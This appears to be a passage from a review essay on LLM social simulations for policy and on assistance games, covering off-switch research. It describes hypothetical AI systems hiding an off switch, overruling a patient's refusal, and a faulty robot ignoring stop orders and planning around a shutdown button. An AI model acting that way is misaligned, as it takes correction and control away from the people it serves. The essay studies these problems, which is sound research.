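*P* is the population and *E*<sub>t</sub> is its environment at step *t*. The function *f* turns them into behaviour, *B*<sub>t</sub>, and *g* updates the environment for the next step. In Schelling's model, *E*<sub>t</sub> is the map of who lives where, *f* is the rule about moving and *g* updates the map.

To test an intervention, a researcher copies the simulation at some step, changes the environment in one copy and lets both continue. The difference between their outcomes is the simulated treatment effect. Nobody can copy a real society, and field experiments on parts of one are expensive and raise ethical problems.

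### Moral norms in an artificial city

Simple models often let agents interact with whoever is nearby. Diallo, Shults and Wildman (2020), in *Minding morality*, argue that this makes policy simulations untrustworthy, because moral norms affect whom people talk to and which rules they obey. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for instance, many epidemiological models predicted how restrictions would slow infections but left out the values that influence whether people comply.

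Diallo and colleagues tested their argument on an existing model of a western city with a majority and a minority group. Its agents grow up, find jobs, marry and have children. Every week they meet relatives, neighbours and colleagues, and these meetings change their attitudes. The researchers added a table giving the probability that two people who meet will interact, depending on their age, sex and group. Two men from the majority who meet in the neighbourhood can always interact (a probability of 1), but a man from the majority never approaches a girl from the minority (0). A humanities scholar estimated these probabilities from experience, published research and discussions with other scholars.

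The team ran three versions of the city for 30 simulated years and measured each group's suspicion of the other, which started at 0.5:

| Version | Suspicion, everyone | Suspicion, minority |
|---|---|---|
| No norms | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Norms | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Norms, plus a policy of encouraging all children to mix | 0.18 | 0.35 |

Suspicion is 38% lower in the last row than in the first, and the middle row shows that the norms account for the whole drop. Comparing only the first and last rows would wrongly attribute the drop to the policy.

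This is a good warning, but it does not show that leaving out norms distorts a policy's estimated effect. The first and last rows differ in both norms and policy. To isolate the policy's effect, a careful modeller would run the city without norms twice, with and without the policy. The policy sets every probability of interaction between children to 1, and without norms those probabilities are already 1, so it would change nothing. Its treatment effect is therefore about zero in both cities, although the norms greatly changed the level of suspicion.

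All of this evidence comes from the simulation. Diallo and colleagues say they are not trying to validate these outcomes, and they don't compare the suspicion scores with a real city's. They also argue that the exact probabilities matter little, because halving every probability below 1 made no significant difference to the total number of interactions. But they don't report how halving affected suspicion, the result a policymaker would care about.

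An ethical calculus should include norms like these in its forecasts because they help an AI predict that people will avoid certain friendships. But they give the AI no reason to regard that avoidance as good.

### Language models in place of rules

The programmer of an agent-based model must decide in advance which circumstances matter. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, give the example of a simulated buyer who purchases a fixed amount when the price and the buyer's need reach set levels. This buyer cannot respond to a rumour or a persuasive advertisement unless the programmer has written a rule for it.

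A language model can replace these rules. At each step, the program gives the model a description of one agent, the agent's memories and what others have just done, and the model generates the agent's next action. The program carries out that action, such as posting a message, which other agents see in the next round. In an early system, Generative Agents (2023), 25 characters in a simulated village spread news and organised group activities without a script. According to Zhang and colleagues, a later platform, OASIS, can run a million agents.

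A drawback of language-model agents is that nobody can read the rule they follow. In Schelling's model, a researcher can trace every move to the 30% threshold. When language-model agents form separate neighbourhoods, they may be reproducing how people choose homes, or they may be repeating the result of an experiment described in the model's training data.

Companies already sell "synthetic audiences" built this way. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) says that many of these products are closed systems designed for marketing, with little support for checking them against human data.

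Staff at the consultancy PwC did publish accuracy figures for a simulator of their own. Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, used it to predict how much people in the United Arab Emirates would visit different kinds of places during the pandemic. A language model played ten invented residents and estimated how likely each was to go out under the restrictions in force. A formula fitted to a year of earlier records then converted the averages into predicted changes in visits. The table compares the typical errors, in percentage points, with those of a conventional statistical model:

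| Place | Statistical model | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Shops and recreation | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.3 | 45.7 |
| Parks | 28.1 | 18.9 |
| Public transport | 38.7 | 52.6 |
| Workplaces | 70.5 | 7.6 |
| Homes | 6.1 | 15.4 |
| Average | 32.5 | 25.8 |

The simulation's average error is 21% lower than the statistical model's only because of the workplaces category. The paper presents the lower average as a success for the simulation, but across the other five categories the simulation's average error is higher, at 29.4 compared with 24.9. The statistical model's error of 70 points for workplaces also suggests that it was a poor model to compare against.

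The simulation's average error was 78.3 without the formula fitted to past records, so most of its accuracy came from data about real people's movements. An AI would not have such data for a policy unlike any tried before.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Researchers can check simulated treatment effects against experiments already run on people. One such test, led by the Harvard psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and published in *Nature* in July 2026, covered 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

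The German newspaper taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* describes how the research team gave OpenAI's GPT-4 each study's design and answer scales, along with profiles of invented participants that included age, education, sex, ethnicity and politics. GPT-4 then answered as each participant. The team compared the simulated answers under different conditions to predict an effect, such as how much more one message raised support for a policy than another.

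The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human volunteers. The correlation also stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so its accuracy did not come only from having seen the results in training.

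However, the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Human forecasters also overestimated the effects. Doubling every estimate does not change a correlation, so a high correlation does not rule out this error. An AI choosing the best of ten messages would usually choose well, because exaggerating all ten effects equally does not change their order. But it could make a serious mistake in deciding whether to send any message, because that decision depends on the size of the effect.

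In the medicine example, a reminder is worth its nuisance only if it raises the chance of taking the pill by more than 0.2. If a simulator predicts 0.3 and the real effect is half that, the assistant will send a reminder that does more harm than good. Halving every prediction would fix this only if the exaggeration were the same everywhere, but it varies between models. *LLMs in the Lab* reports that several chatbots got the direction of effects right in a mathematics task and a social judgement task, but that the sizes varied and Gemini's were consistently too large. Newer models are not necessarily better at this. In the tests of Chiron, leading models from 2026 overestimated or otherwise misjudged effect sizes by far more than Chiron did.

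Ashokkumar's team also checked predictions against 15 megastudies, large projects that each test many interventions at once, with 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of expert forecasters. According to taz, these studies included field experiments. Such experiments usually record what people do, so this result is probably the better guide for an AI used to change behaviour.

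An AI that tailors its actions also needs to know whom an intervention helps. *The AI interviewer* summarises work by Cui and colleagues, who had GPT-4 repeat 154 psychology experiments. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a reminder helps forgetful patients but annoys reliable ones. In another project, described in *Simulating Public Opinion*, GPT-4 chose the right outcome for roughly 78% of published field experiments, but did worse on studies about gender or set outside the West.

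Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points to one of the more useful findings in the *Nature* paper, that the average of human and GPT-4 forecasts was more accurate than either alone. This is possible only if the two make partly different mistakes.

### Realistic answers, wrong effects

There is usually no experiment against which to check a simulation's forecast of a new policy's effects, and researchers have little guidance on when simulations support valid conclusions about people (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026, *This human study did not involve human subjects*). Developers therefore test whether simulated people's answers resemble real people's, and assume that a realistic simulation will also predict what the policy would do.

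That assumption can fail for a simple reason. If the simulator's errors in the average answers with and without the intervention are *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>0</sub>, then:

$$\text{simulated effect} = \text{real effect} + (e_1 - e_0)$$

Errors that are equal in both conditions cancel out, however large they are. Errors in opposite directions add up.

A simulator that overstates a patient's chances by 10 points both with and without a reminder can therefore guide the medicine assistant correctly. A more realistic simulator can lead the assistant to send a reminder it shouldn't if its small errors are in opposite directions.

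Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured how often this matters in practice, using a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The experiment randomly assigned each person to no intervention or to one of 11 interventions, such as reading about the scientific consensus or writing a letter to a future generation. Participants then stated their beliefs about climate change and their support for policies, and could work on a task to have up to eight trees planted.

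Three small language models simulated every participant from a short profile. Li and Ji compared them with two standard regression models fitted to people's answers. Errors are in points on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in a person's answer | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| Average error in a treatment effect | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

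The language models were almost as realistic as the regressions, with errors 1.07 times as large, but their errors about effects were 2.10 times as large. In countries where the simulated answers were more realistic, the simulated effects were not noticeably more accurate, and the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10. Two further experiments, with 20,785 people in all, also showed no reliable link between realism and accuracy about effects.

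Trying to make the simulation more realistic could make it less useful. Li and Ji selected prompts using only people who had received no intervention, as a developer with a new policy would have to. The most realistic prompt gave the model real answers from six similar people, but it increased the error in predicting the intervention's effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions about the trees, that error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A different prompt, which had the model reason from a person's values to beliefs to actions, lowered the error in eight of the nine combinations, but a developer choosing prompts for realism would not reliably have picked it.

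The models were worst at predicting behaviour. Believing in climate change was barely correlated with earning trees among real participants (0.11), but the correlation was 0.39 among the people simulated by GPT-4o-mini. Li and Ji suggest that the models partly infer behaviour from beliefs, so they wrongly predict that an intervention that changes beliefs will also change behaviour. This can only be part of the explanation, because the prompt based on values raised the correlation to 0.75 yet produced the most accurate predicted effects overall.

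The regressions had an advantage because they learned from the participants' own answers, and all three language models were small and dated. Larger models might predict effects better, but a developer could not establish that by checking how realistic their answers were.

The *Nature* study is compatible with these results because GPT-4 put hundreds of varied effects in roughly the right order, which is possible even when its estimates of their sizes are wrong. Li and Ji recommend using simulated effects to screen ideas before a study on people, and reporting results for attitudes and behaviour separately.

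### Tuning a policy inside the simulation

So far, the simulator has only evaluated interventions that people thought of. An AI can also search for new ones by trying thousands of variations on simulated people and keeping whichever scores best.

*PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) simulates social networks. Its simulated users are copies of a small language model from Alibaba's Qwen family, trained on real Twitter posts and reactions. Given a real user's profile and a topic, the trained model correctly predicted the kind of action that user took, such as posting or sharing, about 66% of the time, up from 61% before training.

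A separate program decides which posts each simulated user will see. It uses a method called a contextual bandit, which learns by trial and error while balancing choices that have worked before against ones it knows little about:

1. One neural network predicts the reward for showing a given post to a given user.
2. A second network estimates how far that prediction might be too low, which favours options the program has rarely tried.
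3. The program adds the two figures and shows the posts with the highest totals.
4. The simulated users react, and both networks learn from the reward that follows.

In one test, the goal was to get people with opposing views to interact without insulting each other. The reward for a reaction was:

$$r = \frac{|s_1 - s_2|}{2} \times h \times \max(0,\ 1 - 4\tau)$$

Here *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are the two users' stances, from −1 to 1, *h* is a weight for the type of reaction, and τ is the reaction's toxicity, from 0 to 1. A friendly reply between people at opposite extremes scores the full *h*, while any reply with a toxicity of 0.25 or more scores zero.

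The simulated users were discussing laws against abortion, with 1 meaning support for such laws and −1 opposition:

| Result in the simulation | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions between opposing sides | 4% | 56% |
| Average toxicity | 0.056 | 0.039 |
| Average stance | 0.01 | 0.38 |

In a second test, the program controlled how widely each user's posts spread, and the share of misinformed users fell from 40% to 24%.

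The first two rows of the table show the results the program's designers wanted. The third shows a side effect, in which the average simulated user went from neutral to moderately in favour of anti-abortion laws. The reward formula neither rewarded nor penalised changes in the average stance. A real platform that used this policy might influence a political dispute without anyone having decided to.

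Huang and colleagues measured all these gains in the same simulator they had used for tuning, so the gains are hard to trust even if the simulator is fairly good. Suppose an AI compares 100 policies that would work equally well in reality, and the simulator's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The policy with the highest score will appear to be about 2.5 points better than average, entirely because of error. Testing more policies widens that gap. A program that learns from its own trials can overstate its gains even more, because it keeps returning to situations where simulated people respond better than real ones would.

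In 2018, the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues published evidence that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. If the simulated users don't react this way, the program will keep showing real people posts that anger them and record the result as a success.

*PolicySim* presents simulation as a way to avoid testing risky policies on real users. Simulation could reduce the number of such tests by eliminating bad policies early. It can't replace the final test, because only real users' behaviour can show which of the simulator's errors have inflated a policy's score. Tuning a policy in one simulator and scoring it in another would help, unless both were built on language models that make the same errors about people.

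### The dispute over validation

To check how the whole network behaved, Huang's team fed its simulated users news about the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. The average stance fell and then slowly rose. The team took this as validation because it matched how they expected public opinion to move, but they didn't compare it with polls.

Zhao and colleagues find that many papers rely on this kind of "believability", often by asking people whether an agent's conversation could have come from a human. Believable agents can still be a poor basis for decisions. A slide rule multiplies correctly, but studying one would not teach us how people multiply, or which mistakes they will make when tired. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a simulation that reproduces a pattern without explaining what causes it can't be used to test interventions.

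That conclusion is too strong. GPT-4 predicted the direction and rank of many interventions' effects in unpublished experiments, although nobody can say how. But those were survey experiments much like the ones described in its training data. Past success is weaker evidence that it can predict the effects of a new kind of policy, and Zhao and colleagues are right that knowing the cause would matter more in that case.

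*Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) proposes testing simulators by comparing the reasons that real and simulated people give for a choice, such as price or safety, and checking whether both sets of reasons lead to the same predicted behaviour. This could catch a simulator that gets the right answer for an implausible reason, though the reasons people give are not always the causes of what they do.

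Other critics ask whether a simulation gives consistent results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. They told every agent to be strategic and maximise its points, and changed only the layout of that instruction, from a paragraph to a bulleted list.

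| Model | Change in cooperation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 1 |

With GPT-5.2, the bulleted list lowered the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points. Researchers could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether strategic people tend to cooperate, depending only on whether they used bullets or a paragraph. Other choices, such as how the program displayed the history of the game, hardly mattered. Because nobody could have guessed which details would matter, the paper calls for "robustness audits", in which researchers vary such details and report which conclusions still hold. It recommends light checks for simulations used only to suggest ideas and the strictest checks for those used to support a policy.

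Every method is sensitive to something, including surveys of people, but Ye and Cao's team argue that surveys have established procedures for dealing with this and simulations don't yet. A more serious limit is that a simulation can pass an audit and still be inaccurate. DeepSeek's agents behaved the same way under both layouts, but they might have been equally unlike people under both.

Luo and colleagues want better tests of simulations and conditions on their use. They propose that policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results, simulate a population without its participation, or use a simulation unless identifiable people are accountable for it. Two details of the proposal bear directly on accuracy: the body that commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and the people being simulated should help check it, because they may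 notice false assumptions that engineers miss.

Part of their case is that nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that was never adopted. This is true of a single national reform, but it is less of an obstacle for a reminder or a new letter from the tax office, because an agency can send it to a random half of the recipients and compare the two halves.

Defenders of simulation generally don't claim it is already reliable. In Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico*, Jacy Anthis argues that fairly crude methods have produced promising results, and that social science needs tools fast enough to keep up with a changing society. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues used 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments to train a model whose predictions for new studies were 36% closer to the spread of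 people's answers. By Li and Ji's argument, though, a closer match to people's answers isn't by itself evidence that a model predicts effects more accurately.

A better argument for simulation is that the alternative is often a guess. Officials have to choose policies even without good forecasts, and human forecasters also exaggerate effects. Diallo and colleagues quote the sociologist Nigel Gilbert and co-authors, who wrote in 2018 that when a policy is risky and its setting is complex, it would be "unethical not to" use a model. This supports consulting a simulation, but how much weight to give it depends on whether it has been more accurate than people's guesses in similar cases.

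Some defenders of simulation require less accuracy from the forecasts. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator designed for policymakers to explore together. They can interrupt a scenario, inspect why individual agents acted as they did and compare different courses of events. If a simulated crowd blocks an exit, planners can inspect the real exit, so the exercise is useful even if the simulator's estimate of the delay is wrong. An AI that picks the action with the highest expected value doesn't get this benefit from an inaccurate simulation, because it relies on the estimates themselves.

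Researchers can also combine simulated and real participants, as in the attempts to use digital twins to survey fewer people. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes ways to use a model's predictions to measure an experiment's effect more precisely. An AI could similarly use a simulation to narrow a hundred policies down to three, test those on randomly chosen groups, and use the measured effects in its calculation. It could not run such a test for a policy that has to apply to everyone at once, such as a new currency.

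## How an AI turns a forecast of conduct into a choice

Even an accurate forecast of how people will respond doesn't determine how an AI should use it. The AI can use the forecast only to predict the effects of its actions, and choose the action it expects to produce the response it scores highest. Or it can treat what people do as evidence of what they want, and therefore of what it should aim for. AIs built in these two ways can make opposite choices from the same model of a person, especially when the person objects.

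### Part of the environment, or a partner

Most of the systems described so far treat the person as part of the environment. A programmer sets the values in advance, the model predicts reactions, and the program searches for the action with the best predicted score. The program that chose posts in *PolicySim* worked this way. Suppose the medicine assistant gets a point for each pill taken and predicts that an annoyed patient will switch it off. It gets no points while it is off, so hiding the off switch scores well, and the patient's wish to switch it off counts only as an obstacle.

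Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined an alternative that researchers now usually call an assistance game. It has:

- two players, a human and a robot, who act in the same surroundings and see each other's actions;
- a goal, θ, which the human knows and the robot does not, although the robot starts with a probability for each possible goal;
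- a single payoff, *R*, which depends on θ and which both players receive.

The best pair of strategies, π<sub>H</sub> for the human and π<sub>R</sub> for the robot, maximises the expected total payoff:

$$\max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_R}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

Here *s*<sub>t</sub> is the state of the surroundings at step *t*, the two *a*'s are the players' actions, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later payoffs. The robot always tries to serve the human's goal, whatever that turns out to be. If it learns that someone wants coffee, it should therefore bring them coffee, without wanting any itself.

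Because the human and the robot share the payoff, the human has a reason to teach. In an example from the paper, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Someone with θ = 0.52 who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer only that θ is above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person made one of each instead, their two items would be worth 0.04 less, but the robot would infer that paperclips and staples are about equally valuable and make 50 of each, worth 50.

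Ordinary programs that infer people's goals from their conduct assume that people act as if nobody were watching, so they don't account for this kind of teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier design by Fern and colleagues, in which the person's goal was also hidden from the machine but the person was modelled as part of the environment.

### What asking is worth

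Suppose the medicine assistant could tell the patient's son about her missed doses. Telling him is worth 10 if she would welcome it and −20 if she would feel betrayed. The assistant puts the probability that she would welcome it at 0.6, so telling him scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and doing nothing scores 0.

The assistant could also ask her first, at a cost of 1 for the nuisance, and tell him only if she agrees. She might answer wrongly, by agreeing to something she will regret or refusing something she would have welcomed. The last column of the table gives the range of starting probabilities, in place of 0.6, for which asking beats both alternatives:

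| How often she answers wrongly | Value of asking | Asking is best between |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 | 10% and 95% |
| 20% of the time | 0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 − 1 = 2.2 | 42% and 83% |
| 40% of the time | 0.36 × 10 − 0.16 × 20 − 1 = −0.6 | 64% and 69% |

Asking is worthwhile when the AI is uncertain and the person is a good enough judge. At a starting probability of 0.6, asking is no longer worthwhile once the person is wrong more than about 36% of the time. An AI that is 97% sure should not ask even a perfect judge, because the answer will rarely change what it does.

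Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied this reasoning to whether a robot will let people switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to stop it. If *U* is the plan's value to the human, and the human always judges it correctly, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is:

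$$\Delta = \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\big\}$$

In the example, the two quantities are 10 × 0.6 = 6 and 20 × 0.4 = 8, so waiting is worth 6 more than doing nothing, before subtracting the nuisance. Δ is never negative, so a robot that shares the human's goals and trusts the human's judgement has no reason to disable its off switch.

The result depends on treating the human's decision as evidence about *U*. Suppose the assistant's model correctly predicts that the patient says yes to 60% of requests, but does not connect her answers with what is good for her. Asking then appears to be worth 0.6 × (−2) − 1 = −2.2, which is worse than telling her son without asking. An AI can therefore predict people's answers well and still calculate that asking them is not worthwhile.

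The human also has to be competent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and argue that the car should not give the child an off switch. The car's task is clear and the child is a poor judge, so neither reason for deferring applies. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reached a similar conclusion for a robot that has to estimate people's values from their signals. If the human makes mistakes, the robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain.

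A perfectly rational person can still lack information that the AI has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an assistant that has obtained some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

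| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?", the user should agree only on version 2.0, where running the code has an average value of 2. Always asking is therefore worth 1. The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which is worth 7/4. If it can also tell the user which code it has, the user can approve exactly the two good combinations of version and code, and asking is worth 2.

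An assistant should explain what it knows when it asks the human. Telling the human everything restores the case for deferring to them, but telling them only part of it may not. Garber and colleagues proved that giving the human a little more information, or allowing limited communication, can mean the assistant's best strategy is to defer less often.

### When the AI misjudges people's mistakes

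All these calculations use an estimate of how often people are wrong. If that estimate is too high, an AI designed to serve people can end up overruling them.

Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that the patient would welcome it telling her son, but she says no. The assistant believes that she answers wrongly 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she would welcome it is then 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or 73%. Telling him is worthwhile if that chance is above 67%, so the assistant overrules her. But if she actually answers wrongly only 5% of the time, the chance is 17%, and telling him has an expected value of about −15. The assistant has overruled a refusal that was very probably right, because it overestimated how often she answers wrongly.

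Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this trade-off between obedience and good results in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). A robot that always follows orders repeats every mistake in them. One that infers what the person wants from a series of orders can get better results if its model of the person is right. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. A robot that defers because it is uncertain will therefore defer less as it becomes more certain, which is harmless only if it has learned correctly what the person wants.

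In the team's simulations, robots unaware of some of what the person cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than robots that simply followed orders. An assistant with no concept of privacy, for example, can explain the patient's refusal only as a mistake. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that even mild errors in the model of how people behave may prevent reliable inferences about their goals.

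*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) extends the worry by arguing that a robot that best served people's preferences "would take control away from an irrational human". That would be a benefit if the robot had identified the preferences correctly and a disaster if it hadn't. Conduct alone can't establish which is the case, as the tea-drinker example showed.

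Milli and colleagues propose several defences. One is to give the robot too many possible human concerns rather than too few. In their simulations, robots with irrelevant extra concerns were more obedient than they needed to be, but still learned to do better than blind obedience. Another is to have the robot act on whichever goal makes the person's orders most probable, ignoring its prior beliefs about goals. If people choose noisily rationally, such a robot behaves the same way whatever level of noise it assumes, so the patient's true error rate would no longer matter. A third is a trial period:

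1. The robot obeys its first few orders, ten in the simulations, whatever it infers.
2. It checks how often its model, seeing each order on its own, would have chosen to obey.
3. If the answer is not close to always, the model is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying.

In the simulations, this check improved the results of robots with missing concerns and did not worsen the results of the others. But it can only catch errors that show up in early orders, so it could miss an error involving a patient's son if her first ten requests have nothing to do with him.

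Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that people most need an off switch when everything else has failed, including the robot's reasoning about its own uncertainty. Carey imagines a robot with a 10% chance of a programming error that reverses a sign, making a possible loss of 50 look like a gain of 54. The faulty robot is still uncertain about what the human wants, but it rates the risky action best under every goal it considers, so it ignores an order to stop. Disaster follows in 5% of cases, and the average loss across all cases is 2.5, more than the robot can gain when all goes well.

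A hard-coded stop works whatever the robot believes, just as the rule against lying to the patient held whatever the forecast. It makes the average result positive again, at 0.9. But Carey also shows that if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the place where the button works, it takes that route. The engineers then need a stop that the robot cannot plan around, and Carey does not find a satisfactory way to provide one by adjusting the robot's rewards.

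A more recent reply concerns how the robot interprets people. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a person and a robot taking turns to stack blocks into one of two shapes. At one point, the next block for shape A has to go at the side, whereas for shape B it can go at the side or on top. The person wants A and puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes people ignore it reasons that someone building A would always do this and someone building B would do it half the time. If its earlier probability for A was *b*, it is now:

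$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

When *b* is 0.3, this comes to 0.46, so the robot still assigns B the higher probability and finishes the wrong shape. Whenever *b* starts below one third, nothing the person can do at that point will stop the robot, and assuming the person is more rational does not help.

A robot that treats the move as a deliberate signal instead reasons that someone who wanted B could have made that clear by putting the block on top, so a block at the side must mean A. The person can then steer the robot to either shape, whatever it believed beforehand. This is guaranteed only in games where a single move can reveal the goal. Some researchers also worry that a robot will make mistakes by treating moves as signals when they weren't meant that way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that such a robot still responds more readily to people's actions, which gives them more control over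 the outcome.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether there is a θ to learn. If some values can't be compared, a person may have no single scale on which to weigh privacy against health. An assistance game represents uncertainty about which goal a person has, but assumes that the person has one. The assistant still has reason to ask, because the patient may be a better judge than it is. But it should not expect its uncertainty to disappear, or treat a hesitant answer as a noisy measurement of a definite number.

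### Learning to work with people

Experiments on cooperative games have tested how much a model of people improves an AI's choices. By 2019, AI systems had beaten experts at several games after practising against copies of themselves. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, suspected that this training would fail in games where the players have to cooperate. A partner's mistake can ruin a plan that relied on the partner playing well, whereas an opponent's mistake can only help a player who has prepared for the best possible play.

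Researchers built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. Some agents trained with copies of themselves or with other AI agents. Others trained with a simple model of a person, a network that imitated recorded games between people. The team had about 16 of these recordings for each kitchen layout and set some aside to build a second model, which stood in for a real person in tests. The agents that had trained only with AI scored very well with partners like themselves and much worse with this stand-in. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would circulate in one direction and kept colliding with people who went the other way.

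The team then paired 60 people with the agents in five kitchens. Agents trained with the human model scored higher than the other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people adapted to an inflexible partner, which the stand-in could not do. In the two kitchens with no advantage, the human model also imitated people poorly.

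This is the person-as-environment design, and it worked because everyone was known to want to serve as much soup as possible. It can fail when people's goals are unknown. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent cooking with someone who prefers to make tomato soup. The agent ignored the tomatoes and added onions, producing a mixed soup that didn't match any order.

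For years, researchers could solve assistance games only with a handful of possible goals, because the robot has to plan for every goal the person might have. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. The largest test so far is in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), where an assistant helps a player build one of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses in *Minecraft* without seeing the plan.

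Researchers first used ordinary reinforcement learning to train an assistant for a block-building game. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. *AssistanceZero* separates prediction from choice. One part of a neural network estimates which block belongs in each position, and another predicts the player's next action. The program then uses both to simulate sequences of moves and picks the most promising one.

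To train it, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated player. They compared eight. Two had learned to build by trial and error, without any human data, and the other six drew on 18 recorded games by five people. The table gives the share of the house that three of these players, and real people, had finished when building alone:

| Builder | After 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
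|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that aims to finish the house | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitator of recorded play | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitator that also plans | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The pure imitator was the best at predicting a person's next action, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. The imitator that also planned was slightly less accurate, but it built at a human pace and generally produced better assistants. As with Centaur, predicting single actions accurately did not guarantee a realistic sequence of actions.

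Real players then built a house with each of several assistants and rated each assistant's helpfulness out of 5. *AssistanceZero* averaged 3.1, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for the human expert. *AssistanceZero* also significantly reduced the number of blocks that players had to place or break themselves. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, it often treated the correction as evidence about the plan and removed the other misplaced blocks.

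This is good evidence that learning a person's goal while helping can work on a large scale. But unlike a patient deciding about her son, the players had a transparent blueprint of the house in front of them, so they knew exactly what they wanted. They could also remove a wrong block in a moment. In theoretical work, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to both learn nearly optimal strategies over repeated rounds.

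### Assistants trained on simulated users

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way. A language model would play the user, possibly with further training on real conversations. A study a year later indicates that this further training is essential.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), Suh, Raj and colleagues trained copies of a small chatbot on conversations with different simulated users. One was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model after training on messages real people had written to chatbots. Each simulated user had an aim, such as getting a text shortened, which the chatbot had to work out from the conversation. Two other language models, which knew the aim, scored each conversation, and the chatbot learned to raise its score.

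The researchers then swapped the simulated users. Scores are out of 100:

| Chatbot trained with | Tested with role-playing user | Tested with user trained on real messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| User trained on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 |

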